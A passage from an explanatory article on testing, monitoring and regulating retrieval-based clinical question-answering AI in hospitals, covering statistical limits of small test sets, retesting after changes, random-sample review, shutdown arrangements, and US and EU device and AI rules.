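Finding no dangerous answers among 300 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. In a hospital where 500 clinicians each ask 40 questions a month, a 1% rate would mean 200 dangerous answers a month. The true rate may well be much lower, but the test can't establish that. One dangerous answer among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

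The rule works only if the tests are independent and resemble the questions that clinicians will ask. Ten wordings of each of 30 questions don't amount to 300 independent tests, because a missing passage would affect all ten wordings of a question. Running the same question four times adds even less information. The limit applies to the whole mixture of questions rather than to each subject. If only 20 of the 300 concern thrombolysis, the upper limit for thrombolysis is about 14%. A hospital that cares most about a few high-risk subjects should write most of its questions about them and report the results for each subject separately.

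Reviewers miss some dangerous answers. If they recognize only 80% of them, finding none in the answers to 300 questions is still consistent with a true rate of about 1.25%. Automatic support checkers also miss errors, so a hospital that relies on one for this count should have clinicians read a sample of the answers it passed.

### Changes that require new tests

Approval applies to one combination of generator, embedding model, sources and instructions. A change to any of them can undo earlier results.

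| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Different omissions, refusals and use of passages; retrieval may stop helping | All answer tests, the harm review and the no-retrieval baseline |
| Embedding model | Different passages reach the generator | A full re-index, the retrieval tests, then the answer tests |
| Sources | New documents contradict old ones or crowd them out | Questions on the changed subjects, plus a fixed set on everything else |
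| Prompt | Fewer refusals but more harmful answers, or the reverse | Answer tests, including questions the system should decline |
| Splitting, reranking or number of passages | A condition or exception no longer reaches the generator | Retrieval tests, then high-risk answers |
| Users or purpose | Clinicians ask questions that nobody tested | Every stage from the definition of use onward |

A new prompt needs review even if it seems to change only the wording, because MAM-AI's new prompt made potentially harmful answers more common. Guidelines change more often than prompts, and a hospital can't repeat every test for each update. It can rerun the questions on the affected subject the same day, confirm that the superseded text has been withdrawn, and leave the full test for a fixed date.

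Changes by a vendor are harder to control. Chanda and colleagues chose a generator with downloadable weights for their physician study partly because a hospital can run such a model on its own computers and keep using the same version. A hospital that buys an online service should have a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of changes to the service. It should also send the service the same 50 questions every week and compare the answers, because a sudden shift in doses, sources or refusals may be the first sign of an unannounced update.

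### Monitoring and stopping

Once the system is in general use, complaints are a poor measure of its safety, because physicians report only the errors they notice and the most harmful errors may go unnoticed. Reviewers should therefore read a random sample of answers as well as every complaint.

If reviewers read 50 answers a week and 1% of answers are dangerous, there is a 13% chance that they will find none in four weeks. If an update raises the rate to 3%, they would expect to find six in four weeks and would almost certainly find at least one. A sample of this size can detect a large deterioration within a month, but not a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. The hospital needs an additional sample of answers about doses and contraindications because these subjects are high-risk.

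The system should store each question with the retrieved passages, the answer, and the versions of the generator, prompt and collection. If a reviewer discovers that an old dosing table got into the collection, the hospital can use these records to find every physician who received an answer based on it. The records may contain patients' details, so they need the same protection as the chart.

Residents deserve separate attention because they use these tools heavily. Nonalgorithmic describes a brain-imaging study by Scarampi and colleagues in which 36 young adults viewed pictures they had to remember, could forget, or would be reminded of. When they expected a reminder, their brain activity usually resembled forgetting. Remembering pictures is very different from learning medicine, so the finding is only a reason to investigate. A training program could do so by testing residents on similar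 cases without the tool at the start and end of the year.

The hospital should name a senior clinician who can switch the system off at once, and a deputy for nights and weekends. Neither should need approval from a committee or the vendor. Any user should be able to report a dangerous answer directly to the person on duty. It is often enough to stop part of the system, for example by blocking questions about anticoagulants. Before restarting, someone has to identify the cause, fix it and repeat the tests whose results the fix could affect. Staff also need a fallback, such as a current copy of the guideline and an independent drug reference, or they will be reluctant to stop a system they depend on.

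### US and EU rules

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as brain scans or heart tracings.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's data, studies or guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
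- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. For the last condition, the agency looks for a plain description of the software's purpose, inputs, method and supporting evidence, and for a warning when relevant patient data are missing. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements on software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption.

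Citations help a retrieval system meet the fourth condition but don't guarantee that it does. The FDA does not exempt software for decisions so urgent that the professional has no time to review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that finds guideline passages for a planned clinic visit could therefore qualify for the exemption, while the same tool sold for deciding on thrombolysis within minutes might not. Because eligibility depends on the developer's intended use, a hospital has another reason to write its own definition of use and compare it with the vendor's.

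The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a physician can review. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, generally does not cover software that only stores documents or performs a simple search. Software that provides information for diagnosing or treating individual patients is generally a device in class IIa or higher, and an independent organization must assess it before sale. The class rises to IIb if a decision based on the software could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A thrombolysis tool could easily belong in class III. Hospitals that build a device for their own use can avoid some of these requirements, but only if, among other conditions, they have a quality management system and justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

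The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is, or is a safety component of, a medical device requiring independent assessment. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, including measures that help users stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign competent people to the oversight. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The duties for high-risk medical devices were originally set to apply from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2, 2028. Either way, these high-risk duties do not yet apply in December 2026, although the device regulation does.

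Critics can argue that the US approach is too loose because it treats the chance to review a source as a safeguard. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians reviewed the sources, but most still gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. According to Jeannot, the editorial accompanying the *JAMA* study warned that a citation does not guarantee a correct interpretation. An exempt product can also reach hundreds of thousands of clinicians without its maker having to show the FDA how often it is wrong.

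The argument against lengthy assessment is that, without the tool, a hurried physician often faces a question outside her specialty with no time to search. If the tool corrects more errors than it introduces, a long assessment delays that benefit, and a new assessment for each major update may keep an older and weaker model in use. European physicians already have less choice. Gesund.at reports that OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU in spring 2026 but doesn't give the reason.

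The evidence on over-reliance supports stricter rules for uses such as emergency dosing, where a wrong answer can injure a patient before anyone has time to check it. It is a weaker reason to restrict literature search by physicians who have time to read the papers. Regulatory clearance of a product doesn't cover the protocols a hospital uploads or the shorthand its staff type, so the hospital has to test the system with those itself.
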